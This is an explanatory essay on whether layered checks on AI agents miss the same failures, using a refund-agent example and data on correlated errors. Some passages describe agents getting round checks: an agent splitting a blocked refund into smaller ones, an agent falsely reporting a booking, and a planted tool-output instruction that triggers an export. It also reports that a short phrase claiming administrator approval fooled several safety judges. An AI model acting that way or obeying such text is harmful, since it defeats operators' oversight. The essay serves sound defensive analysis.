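# Do task evaluations, safety checks and certification of AI agents miss the same failures?

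## What the layers check, and what it means to miss the same failure

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools (a database query, an email, a payment), together with the software, permissions and instructions it runs with. Because an agent's mistakes can cost money or leak data, developers and operators score its results on test tasks, screen its actions for harm, block certain actions by fixed rule, verify who the agent is and whom it acts for, and ask outside assessors to certify the product or the company behind it. Each of these checks is a layer, and engineers call using several layers together defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes defence in depth as having several protections, so that safety holds even if some of them fail. It favours this approach over searching for one extremely dependable technique, because no single technique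 guarantees enough safety.

Operators may justify a stack of checks by claiming that each layer catches failures the others cannot detect, or that a given failure is unlikely to get past every layer. Either claim can be true without the other. Testing either one starts with identifying what each layer checks.

### Five checks on a refund agent

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle refunds. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and calls a payment tool. Shop policy requires it to confirm who the customer is, refund only that customer's orders, stay within $500 and get a clear yes before paying. These are ordinary rules; the retail policy in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark that simulates customer-service conversations, also requires the agent to authenticate the user, help only one user per conversation and get explicit confirmation before changing an order. A run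 is the full record of one attempt at a task, including every message, tool call and result.

An outcome check reads the state of the shop's systems after a run and scores whether the run reached the required end result, usually as pass or fail. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes this final state from the transcript, since an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. For a refund, the guide sketches a test that the support ticket's status is "resolved" and the refund's status is "processed". This test catches an agent that promises a refund and never issues it, but misses one that skipped the customer's confirmation, because the final state looks the same either way. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) identifies how the agent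 reached the outcome as the blind spot of outcome checks.

Evaluators often combine the outcome check with other checks. Anthropic's sketch also requires a call to an identity-verification tool and has a language model grade the agent's tone. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, keeps each task's original success test and adds tests for damage, so an agent that deletes unrelated browsing history along with the history it was asked to delete no longer counts as successful. Some checks don't produce a clear pass or fail. *AgentEval* (2026) also allows "unknown" and "invalid" results, which matters if, say, the refund database was offline when the checker queried it. An operator who records unknown results as passes creates misses just through how the results are recorded.

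A safety evaluator estimates whether behaviour is harmful. It is usually a classifier or a model judge, which is a language model set up to give a verdict on an action, an answer or a run. It reads text, such as a proposed tool call or a whole transcript, either before or after the action. Some evaluators return a score, which the operator compares with a threshold. The judges that Yang (2026) studied in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* return one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. In the shop, a safety evaluator might stop the agent from emailing a customer's home address to a stranger who claims to be her husband. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses a similar rule, which forbids emailing personal information to anyone outside an approved list. Ordinary code can look up the list, but whether a message contains personal information depends on its meaning, which only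 a fallible judge can evaluate. Ray therefore gives each judge a miss rate, the share of real violations it passes, and a false-alarm rate, the share of compliant actions it flags. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other.

A guarantee check is a rule, permission or proof whose verdict is exact within a stated scope and under stated assumptions. Many guarantee checks work as gates, which run before an action and can block it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a gateway that does this. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the gateway intercepts every tool call that passes through it and evaluates the call outside the agent's own code. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* uses a refund tool as its example. The engine allows or denies each call, with deny as the default, based on who is calling, which tool they want to use and what parameters they supply.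 It therefore denies a $5,000 refund regardless of the customer's reasons for requesting it.

"Exact" here means exact relative to the rule as written. In AWS's example, the requirement allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the code allows only amounts below 500, so the gate would block a refund of exactly $500. The rule also checks one request at a time, so ten refunds of $499 to the same person would all pass unless another component supplies a running total. This is why Ray's example includes a separate daily cap on total transfers to each recipient.

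An identity check verifies which agent is acting, for whom, and with what authority. It reads a credential, typically at the start of a session or at each call, and accepts or rejects it. It would catch the shop's marketing agent trying to use the refund tool without authorization. AWS's example puts an identity condition (only the user "John" may process refunds) in the same policy as the amount limit, so two kinds of check can sit inside one piece of software and both depend on it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes identity from reliability: an agent with valid credentials can still refund the wrong order.

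Certification is a third party's statement that a product or organisation met a written standard at a given time. Before launch or at intervals, the assessor reads documents and procedures, and sometimes test results, then grants or withholds a certificate. An assessor might find that the shop has no procedure for retesting the agent when the supplier replaces the underlying model, a weakness that checks on individual runs would not reveal. What a certificate covers depends on the standard. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, covers the management system. Hsu and colleagues, who assign each layer its own unit of analysis, point out that it does not cover the behaviour of any particular agent.

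### Three meanings of "certified"

The word "certified" has a different meaning in each of three of these five places. A cryptographic certificate is a signed piece of data in which an issuer vouches that a key or credential belongs to a named agent; anyone who holds the issuer's public key can detect tampering. A conformity certificate records an assessor's finding about a product or organisation. A mathematically certified bound is a theorem. Ray uses "certified" in this sense to mean either that a gate enforces a rule at every step, given correct answers to the basic questions the rule depends on, or that the probability of missing a violation stays below some figure under explicit statistical assumptions. Ray adds that neither amounts to "universal semantic safety". A gate that refuses every refund, for example, can meet the statistical bound.

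The refund agent could hold all three and still pay the wrong customer. Its credential is genuine, the shop's management system is in order, and the $80 payment is well below the limit.

### Coverage and redundancy

Layers that look for different failures provide coverage. The outcome check finds unpaid refunds, the identity check finds impostors, and neither could replace the other. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) makes a coverage claim when it treats evaluation, governance, run-time control and assurance as complementary because they answer different questions. Layers that look for the same failure but err on different cases provide redundancy. If the shop uses both a fixed rule and a model judge to screen for refunds to the wrong person, it hopes the judge will catch those the rule misses.

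Showing coverage requires listing the failures that matter and showing, for each one, that at least one layer has access to the information that would reveal it, and preferably that the layer has caught real instances. Huang tracks this explicitly, marking each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. Evidence for redundancy is harder to collect, because every layer has to be tested on the same failures and its misses recorded. Separate accuracy figures for each layer are not enough, as the arithmetic below shows.

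A miss is a failure that a layer was supposed to catch but didn't. The identity check that admits the genuine refund agent has not missed anything when that agent then pays out $5,000. If two checks flag mostly different runs, that may only be because they have different jobs. The low overlap is then evidence of coverage, but little evidence about redundancy.

### A thousand harmful actions

Suppose two layers, A and B, are each meant to stop the same 1,000 harmful actions, and each misses 100. Anywhere from 0 to 100 actions could get past both, depending on how many of the same actions they miss.

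| How the misses relate | Both miss | Joint miss rate | Added coverage of B | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B miss the same 100 actions | 100 | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| The misses are independent | 10 | 1% | 90 | 0 |
| A and B have no miss in common | 0 | 0% | 100 | −0.11 |

The joint miss rate is the share of failures that every layer misses. In the independent case, B misses one in ten of the actions that A let through, the same rate as for all actions, so 10 get past both. Added coverage is the number of failures a new layer catches that the existing layers all missed. Each layer has a 10% miss rate in every row, so the shop cannot tell which row it is in by testing the layers separately.

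The last column, φ (phi), is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes/no indicators: "A missed this action" and "B missed this action". Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the identity that ties it to the joint miss rate. With p_A and p_B for the two miss rates,

joint miss rate = p_A × p_B + φ × √(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B)).

Here both miss rates are 0.1, so the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09φ. A φ of 0.5 gives 0.055, or 55 actions, more than five times the figure for independent layers. B would still catch 45 of the 100 actions that A missed. Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that correlation shrinks the gain from a second layer without removing it.

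φ needs some care when the layers differ in quality. Suppose B misses 500 actions, among them all 100 of A's. B then adds nothing, yet φ comes to only 0.33, because that is the highest value these unequal miss rates allow. Yang therefore reports φ alongside its attainable maximum. Nor does a φ of zero make a layer good. If B misses 500 actions independently of A, half of A's misses still get through, and Yang warns against reading independence as usefulness for this reason. I would put more weight on added coverage, which counts the thing a buyer of a second layer is paying for.

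The table covers two layers. A third independent layer with the same miss rate would cut the 10 joint misses to 1, and stacking is attractive because the miss rates multiply in this way. But if 20 of the 1,000 actions are refunds that an outdated returns policy wrongly permits, and every layer checks against that policy, all of them will miss those 20, however many layers the shop adds. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for layered guardrails, calls the probability of such shared failures the common-cause mass and shows that extra layers cannot certify a joint miss rate below it. With three or more layers, the pairwise φ values also no longer determine the joint miss rate, so the joint misses have to be counted directly.

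The counts also depend on how we treat actions sent to a human reviewer. Suppose B lets 70 harmful actions through and sends another 30 to a reviewer. B has 70 misses if we assume a reviewer stops those 30, and 100 if we assume nobody reviews them. Yang has no data on the human reviewers and therefore reports results under both assumptions.

### Why false alarms accumulate

A harmful action gets through only if every layer misses it, but a single layer is enough to stop a legitimate refund. If each layer wrongly stops 50 of 1,000 legitimate refunds, two independent layers together stop about 98, and five stop about 226. If all the layers stop the same 50, the total stays at 50, so overlap reduces the number of refunds wrongly stopped, even though it lets more harmful actions through.

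Guarantee checks also add to the total. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) notes that a gate without the information to tell a safe request from an unsafe one can refuse both, which avoids the harm but also blocks the safe request. If a shop accepted returns for only 30 days, a refund gate with no access to delivery dates would have this problem.

Estimates from separate tests can also be too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed stacked seven safeguards around a chat model. They calculated a false-refusal rate of 0.60 from the individual safeguards but measured 0.83 on the assembled stack. When layers run in sequence, earlier ones can change the input to later ones, which a calculation from separate tests leaves out. The shop could instead block an action only when both A and B object. With independent layers, false alarms would drop to two or three per 1,000, but 190 of the 1,000 harmful actions would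 now get through, because a miss by either layer would let an action pass.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Few kinds of evidence measure all of these quantities. Recorded runs often lack an independent list of their failures, and Huang cautions that a run isn't necessarily compliant just because no method flags it. A fixed set of labelled actions solves that problem but doesn't show how the agent reacts to being blocked. If a gate refuses an $800 refund, the agent may try two $400 refunds instead. Ray shows that scores from runs without the gate don't necessarily predict what happens once blocking changes the agent's later proposals.

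| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Failures that a check can never detect from what it reads; limits on the joint miss rate under stated assumptions | How often those failures occur |
| Recorded runs scored by several methods | Coverage: failures that only one method flags | The joint miss rate, unless someone labels the failures independently |
| Labelled failures put to every layer | Joint miss rate, added coverage and φ on that set | Rates on other failures, or against an attacker who adapts |
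| Experiments that add or remove a layer while the agent runs | The layer's net effect, including the agent's response to a refusal | Which layers share errors, unless the experimenters log every verdict |
| Certification documents | What an assessor examined, against which standard, and when | Miss rates of the deployed agent, unless the assessor measured them |
| Incident reports | That particular layers missed a real failure, and sometimes their common cause | Any rate, since the reports do not count all the failures that layers caught |

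## Theory: what each kind of check can observe and enforce

An outcome check that reads only the shop's database cannot detect whether the refund agent skipped the customer's confirmation, no matter how thorough the check is. Huang generalises this into a condition that any check must meet for its verdicts to be exact, however capable the software or person performing it.

### Runs that look alike

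Every check receives some part of a run, such as the final state, the full log or a single proposed call. Two runs look alike to a check if it receives the same thing from both. Huang shows that an exact checker for a property exists if and only if, for every two runs that look alike, either both have the property or neither does.

If two runs look the same to a checker but only one breaks the rule, the checker gets the same input for both, so it returns the same verdict and is wrong about one of them. If runs that look the same always either all break the rule or all follow it, an exact checker exists in principle, because a table could list the right verdict for each possible input. Computing those verdicts may still be impossible in practice.

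Computer scientists have long used this notion of looking alike. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define two executions as indistinguishable to an observer when both produce the same observations in the same order. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) applies the argument to teams of agents. A monitor that sees only the structure of their cooperation, without the record of what each piece of work was supposed to deliver, cannot reliably judge properties that depend on that record.

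Probabilistic monitors face the same limit. *The Agent Knew* (2026) compares pairs of simulated worlds that are identical until the agent sees some decisive fact. Until then, any monitor is equally likely to raise an alarm in either world. This holds even for a monitor that reads the model's internal activations, because the text so far determines those activations. The paper proposes having the gate fetch the missing fact before the action goes ahead.

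A gate sometimes can't look up a fact it needs, as when a refund gate has no access to delivery dates. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) proves that if such a gate sometimes allows a valid action, it will sometimes allow an invalid one that looks the same to it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) takes the cautious approach of authorising a call only with a proof that the call would be acceptable in every state the agent cannot rule out.

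Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, shows that adding a monitor sharpens a group's judgement only if the new monitor separates two inputs that no existing monitor separates. Each monitor sorts the possible inputs into classes and cannot distinguish inputs within the same class, so a new monitor adds nothing if the existing ones already make all its distinctions. The condition concerns what a monitor actually tells apart, so a second model reading the same transcript can meet it by noticing a difference the first overlooks, but an identical copy of the first model, run the same way, cannot.

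### Three viewpoints

Huang distinguishes three viewpoints on a run. An assessor works from the finished log, sometimes with extra information the agent never saw, such as which fault a benchmark's designers planted. The agent has only the text it has received and produced so far when it makes a decision. A gate can use that text and one proposed call, and must return a decision before the call executes.

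The requirements below come from Huang's study of a customer-service agent for a phone company.

| Requirement | Assessor with the finished log | Agent at the moment of decision | Gate at a single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never restore a line after a record has shown that its contract ended | Can decide | Can decide, from the records it has read | Can enforce, if it keeps the earlier record |
| Run a diagnostic after every repair | Can decide | Can tell that a diagnostic is due, but not whether one will follow | Cannot enforce |
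| Never tell the customer a fault is fixed without a healthy diagnostic | Can decide, if the log holds what the agent saw | Can decide | Cannot enforce, because this gate refuses only tool calls |
| Never restore a line whose contract has really ended | Cannot decide | Cannot decide | Cannot enforce |

The rule about restoring lines needs rewording before a gate can use it. As written, it says that once a record shows an ended contract, no restoration may follow. A gate can't check future calls, so the reworded rule allows each proposed restoration only if no earlier record showed an ended contract. The same completed runs satisfy both versions. The guarantee then holds if every restoration call passes through the gate and the state the gate checks is still current when the call executes.

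The last row differs from the first because the phone company's records may be wrong. Two runs can leave identical logs although the contract has ended in only one of them, so no checker that reads only the logs can be right about the contract in both. This problem would disappear only if the logs recorded the complete true state of the world, which the logs in published collections of runs do not.

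What the agent has read matters for detecting errors of reasoning. In one of Huang's examples, the agent reads that a customer still has plenty of data, says so, and then sells a top-up that would be justified only if the data had run out. The sale breaks none of the listed rules about actions. A support check catches the error by testing whether what the agent has read still supports the action and every premise behind it. This check can miss policy violations, because an agent can have well-supported reasons for an action that company policy forbids.

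Some requirements concern several runs at once, so an assessor cannot check them from any of the three viewpoints. For example, if a shop wants its agent to give the same answer whenever a customer repeats a request, the assessor has to compare logs from different runs.

### What a gate can enforce

Ray asks which policies a gate can enforce perfectly, assuming it gets correct answers to the factual questions its rules depend on. The gate sees a proposed action and the history of actions that have already taken effect, then allows the action, blocks it or replaces it with another. Perfect enforcement means that the gate never lets a violation through, whatever the agent proposes, and never blocks or alters anything in a sequence of actions that complies with the policy.

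A deterministic gate can meet both demands exactly when the policy satisfies two conditions. First, every violation must become final at a specific action, so that nothing the agent does afterwards can correct it. Theorists call such a policy a safety property. Second, the gate must have enough memory to recognise that action. Ray allows the gate a finite set of modes, a fixed number of stored values, and a separate counter for each recipient or similar key. "Send nothing after the user revokes access" meets both conditions, as does a daily cap on transfers to each recipient if the gate has a trusted clock.

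A violation of the rule "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" never becomes final, because however long the agent waits, it could still confirm at the next step. The gate has to allow or block the payment before it knows whether a confirmation will come. If it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that was about to comply. If it allows the payment and the agent never confirms, the money is gone and the policy is broken. Older enforcement theory lets a monitor hold the payment back until the confirmation arrives, but Ray's gate must decide immediately. Letting it substitute actions or decide at random doesn't help. The diagnostic after a repair has the same limit, since refusing calls cannot make an action happen.

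Designers can handle duties to act in other ways:

- They can give the enforcing software the power to act. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, separate actions that an enforcer can suppress from actions it can cause. Under European privacy law, for instance, an enforcer can see to it that personal data gets erased if the system lets it trigger the deletion.
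- They can remind the agent. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an engine for in-car assistants that calculates which actions the policy still requires, given what the agent has observed and now proposes. It returns the missing actions to the model ready to execute.
- They can check a plan in advance. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, have the agent write a plan before it calls any tool, and an automated verifier tests whether every path to the plan's end satisfies the rules, including rules that require later actions. The agent may still depart from the plan, so the proof secures a duty only if the agent follows the plan to the end.
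- They can turn part of the duty into a prohibition. A gate could refuse to hand the customer over to a human until the diagnostic has run.

The prohibition is the easiest of these to add to an existing gate, but the agent can satisfy it by stopping, which can itself cause harm. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an assistant that pays a holding deposit on a flat, after which the letting agency's agent demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID. A monitor correctly stops the process, and the user loses the deposit because the application is incomplete. Bhatia and Neuman propose attaching a compensating action to the credential that authorises the payment, so that a halt triggers an attempt at recovery.

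Even an enforceable rule can be hard to analyse in advance. Ray proves that no program can decide in every case whether a set of rules could ever block anything, if the rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. A more restricted language, with counters that only go up, avoids this problem and can still express caps, quotas and revoked access.

### When the gate depends on a model judge

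The perfect gate requires correct answers to its factual questions, which a fallible judge cannot guarantee for rules such as the one about emailing personal information. Ray shows that any fixed body of information sets a lowest false-alarm rate for each miss rate, which no rule, ensemble or wrapper using the same information can beat. Combining two mediocre judges that read the same text may improve on either one, but only more information can lower the limit, and sometimes it doesn't. The result covers a single decision, where the gate's earlier refusals haven't changed the judge's input.

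Ray also tested how well judges use the information they are given. The test used 123 pairs of cases built from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. Both cases in a pair had the same action and the same instruction wording, but in one the instruction came from the user and in the other it came from text returned by a tool, where an attacker could have planted it. A judge that sees only the action can do no better than 50% at picking out the unauthorised case. When the judges could see the source of the instruction, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 96.7% and one with 3 billion scored 56.1%, but one with half a billion stayed at 50%, so seeing the source did not help it.

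An operator can tune a judge's threshold on known violations so that the expected share of unsafe runs stays below a target, δ. For a run of H steps, this means holding the miss rate at each step to δ/H. The method assumes that violations in deployment resemble those in the tuning set. An attacker can defeat that assumption by changing what the judge reads, for instance by planting reassuring text in a tool's output, while the action itself stays the same. Let η̄ be the largest increase in the miss rate that such changes can produce at any threshold, within some budget such as a number of added tokens. Ray's bound is then

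expected share of unsafe runs ≤ min(1, δ + H × η̄).

With a 5% target, 20 steps and an η̄ of one percentage point, the bound rises from 5% to 25%. Ray produced larger increases by adding one 16-token phrase claiming an administrator's prior approval, which raised the miss rate at a fixed threshold by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. If η̄ is 20 points, the bound reaches 100% within five steps and provides no guarantee, although the actual rate may be lower. The operator can compensate by tuning to a stricter target, but only after verifying that η̄ is below δ/H, which is a quarter of a percentage point in the 20-step example.

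The guarantee can be useless even without an attacker. When Ray tuned 23 judges to a target miss rate of 5%, the resulting threshold for every judge was to block everything. This is little evidence about the judges themselves, because the tuning used half of a set of 35 violations, which is fewer than the 19 examples the standard formula needs to certify a 5% miss rate for any judge that lets some actions through.

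### What a valid credential settles

The same theorem applies to identity checks. A check that receives a credential and a proposed call can decide exactly what those two inputs determine, such as whether a trusted issuer signed the credential and whether the call falls within the credential's limits. If the refund agent presents the same valid credential and requests the same $80 refund in two runs, the check must treat both runs alike, even if the customer is owed the money in only one of them.

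*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent authorised to issue refunds up to a set amount. The agent's authorisation doesn't show whether a given refund needs a manager's approval or the customer's consent. An operator could write either condition into a gate, but the gate would need data that the credential doesn't contain.

A credential also doesn't record what the user asked for. In an example from *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), a user asks for a summary, and a planted instruction leads the agent to propose an export that its credential also permits. Stronger cryptography doesn't solve this problem. *AI Identity* (2026) considers secure hardware that confirms an agent is running the code its operator loaded, and a cryptographic proof that the agent held valid authorisation. Both remain correct when an attacker has hijacked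 the agent's reasoning.

The gap narrows if part of the request is recorded in a form that software can check. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), whoever starts a session declares in advance which resources and action types the task needs and which resources are off limits. The check compares each action with that declaration, which can restrict the agent's existing permissions but not add to them. If the declaration for a summary task doesn't list exports, the check would block the export. It would still allow a refund to the wrong customer in a session that lists refunds.

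Bhatia and Neuman argue that no check can definitively verify what the user wanted, because intent has no formal definition and nobody can observe it afterwards. They want systems to report a pass or fail for the rules and, separately, an explicitly uncertain estimate of whether the action matches the user's intent. Verifiable Intent, a payment standard from Mastercard and Google, binds a purchase to an amount, a merchant and a time window. Bhatia and Neuman consider its engineering sound but its name misleading, because the cryptography does not enforce the user's open-ended instructions. Their general claim is most convincing for ambiguous requests. When the request is clear, as when someone asks for a summary and gets an export, the user can say quite reliably that this wasn't what they wanted, although the data may already have left the system.

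### How often, and on what input

The theorem requires only two possible runs that look alike but differ in the property, so a blind spot it identifies could account for half of all failures or almost none. Huang's comparison of several methods on 456 recorded runs is one attempt to estimate that share.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined 126 requirements from the policies of three agent benchmarks and judged that deterministic checks could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. The rest concerned tone, invented information, following a set procedure, and rules that need common-sense interpretation. This is encouraging for builders of gates, but the figure counts requirements rather than failures, so a rule that agents break daily counts as much as one they never break. A language model also wrote one of the three policies. Of the 80 agent security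 and safety benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 85% did not state verifiable requirements.

An exact verdict also depends on accurate input, which can go out of date between the check and the action. In an example from *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026), an AI agent at an insurer is allowed to approve claims below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but it no longer authorizes the payment.

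The input can also be incomplete, so Hublet and colleagues require the system to report every relevant action to the enforcer. An attacker may also have written part of the input. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that rules using more of a run's history can draw finer distinctions, but then depend on content that an attacker can influence. Giving a check more information to remove a blind spot therefore also makes it depend on more input that may be unreliable. Even true facts can mislead if someone has chosen which ones to show, and Huang acknowledges that none of the methods in the study would detect this.

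A wrong record can hide a failure from all three viewpoints, as the outdated returns policy did from every layer in the shop. If the phone company's database lists an ended contract as active, the agent, the gate and the assessor's rule checker all detect no error in restoring the line.

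## Theory and older experiments: why separate checks can still fail together

Two checks can both use complete, accurate information and still miss the same failures, because some cases are hard for both. Software engineers worked out the mathematics of this in the 1980s while studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. Engineers borrowed the idea from hardware, where duplicate parts usually wear out at different times. Software instead fails because of mistakes in the program, and separate teams may make the same ones.

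### Some cases are harder than others

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) imagine a large population of programmers who could have written a given program. The difficulty θ (theta) of an input is the share of those programmers whose programs would get it wrong. The same idea works for safety checks if θ is the chance that a check, drawn at random from all those a team might have built, misses a given failure.

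Suppose a developer draws two checks independently from this population. On a case with difficulty θ, both miss with probability θ². Averaging over all cases gives

joint miss rate = average of θ² = p² + Var(θ).

Here p, the average of θ, is the miss rate of a single check, and Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty differs between cases. A variance can't be negative, so the joint miss rate is never below p², the rate for independent checks. It equals p² only if every case is equally hard.

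The effect can be large. Take 1,000 harmful actions and two checks that each miss 100 of them on average. Suppose that 900 of the actions are easy, so that each check misses them 1% of the time, and 100 are hard, so that each check misses them 91% of the time. Then

p = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.10

joint miss rate = 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² ≈ 0.083.

The second check catches only 17 of the 100 actions that the first check missed, so about 83 get past both. If the misses were independent, 10 would. The overlap is larger because 91 of the 100 were hard actions, and the second check misses nearly all of those too. The correlation φ between the misses is 0.81, although neither check copied anything from the other.

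Adding more checks reduces the number of undetected actions only slowly. A third check from the same population would leave about 75 actions undetected, compared with 1 if the checks failed independently, and five checks would still leave about 62.

High reliability doesn't remove the problem either. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would bring the failure probability below one in a billion. With the spread of difficulty they assume, reaching that level takes seventeen programs. They invented the spread for illustration, since they had little data on how difficulty varies in real software.

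If more than half the population of versions gets some input wrong, adding versions to a majority vote makes a wrong majority more likely. A stack in which any one layer can block an action avoids this problem, but an operator who lets three model judges vote would face it.

The formula describes the average over all the pairs a developer might draw. Eckhardt and Lee point out that a particular pair could fail on completely different inputs, so an operator who wants to know how much the failures of two existing checks overlap still has to test those two.

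*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) extends the argument from programs to the methods engineers use to find faults in them. A fault that a method misses once is probably hard to find with that method, so a second attempt is likely to miss it too. The same reasoning applies when a model judge reads the same transcript twice. If the judge's answers vary between readings, the second may catch a failure the first missed, but usually less often than the judge's overall miss rate suggests.

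### When the hard cases differ

Eckhardt and Lee's two programs come from the same population and so share one difficulty function. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, so that a case can be hard for one and easy for the other. With θ_A and θ_B for the two difficulties,

joint miss rate = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

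The covariance, Cov, is positive if cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. It is negative if they tend to be easy for B, and the pair then does better than two independent checks would.

In the example, suppose each check still finds 100 of the 1,000 actions hard, but a different 100. The other 800 are easy for both. The joint miss rate is

0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.91 × 0.01 = 0.0019,

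or about 0.19%.

| Which actions are hard | Covariance | Actions both checks miss | Share of A's misses that B catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 for both checks | 0.0729 | 83 | 17% |
| All actions are equally hard | 0 | 10 | 90% |
| A different 100 for each check | −0.0081 | 2 | 98% |

Littlewood and colleagues concede that negative covariance may be unlikely between two versions of a program. They find it more plausible between methods of fault detection, such as testing and inspection, because these can target different kinds of fault. The refund shop's $500 gate and its model judge can differ in the same way. But much of that benefit is coverage rather than redundancy, because the gate's designers never meant it to recognise the wrong customer.

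The formula also covers failures hidden by a wrong record, such as the phone company's contract error. In these cases, θ is 1 for every check that relies on the record.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the covariance formula to one AI system that writes software and another that checks it. Ghanem proposes measuring the link between them by dividing the rate at which the checker misses the writer's own flaws by the rate at which it misses independently planted flaws. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. If the checker misses 30% of the writer's flaws and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3.

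Standards for independent verification rely on separate staff, management and budgets, but two companies can meet those conditions and still license the same model. Ghanem therefore wants assessors to measure independence for each pair. His broader hypothesis is that AI systems with a shared origin fail together when they build, defend and attack software, but nobody has tested this across all three roles.

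### Twenty-seven launch programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. They received 15 examples with correct answers, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

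Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared each program's 241 output values with those of a reference program. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst got 99% of the inputs right. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 127 joint failures, so joint failures were roughly ten times as common as predicted.

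Some of the shared mistakes involved geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0° or 180°, but more than one program checked for only one of these. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Comparing cosines made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times, so checks can share a weakness and still rarely fail together because of it.

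Knight and Leveson anticipated several objections. Most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience outside their degrees, but the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained mistakes that others had made. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, but a company that can't afford to write a whole system several times would probably duplicate only a small, critical part. Knight and Leveson also acknowledged that their result might not extend to other applications. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures predicts, not that it doesn't work, and they advised against relying on it where lives are at stake until there was more evidence.

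The dispute over design diversity continued. According to Popov and Strigini's *Reliability of Diverse Systems*, opponents claimed that better engineering of a single version would bring similar benefits with less cost and complexity. Supporters answered that nobody had proved this and that diversity was obviously advantageous. By 2001 there was clear evidence that several versions are more reliable than one, but *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) still found no agreement on how much more. Knight and Leveson's experiment refutes independence for one problem, but it can't settle the dispute because it doesn't compare several ordinary versions with one expensive version.

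### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same launch specification to AI coding agents. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to generate 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Of these 48, 27 made no errors on a million inputs. Even so, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

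Using a different vendor's agent often didn't help. Ron and colleagues could calculate φ for 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, and in 87 of these, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common error was again geometric. Many programs tested whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by calculating the circle through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

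Majority voting still reduced errors. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, and groups of three on 131. But more than half of the individual failures came from one bad program, which the other two in a group could easily outvote. The worst group of three failed on 419 inputs, because voting can't correct an error that two of the three programs share.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used a broader set of tasks, with 224 programming-contest problems and programs from twelve models in five languages. It excluded problems that were very easy or very hard for the models, and programs that failed three basic tests. On ordinary test inputs, about 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size, about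 72% did.

A vote among five programs from different models raised the share of problems solved completely from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. The same-model groups still solved more problems than the mixed ones (0.94 against 0.91), so an operator shouldn't choose checks on diversity alone.

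Changing the prompt made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed. This suggests that rewriting a judge's instructions may not create a second, independent judge, although judging an action is a different task from writing code.

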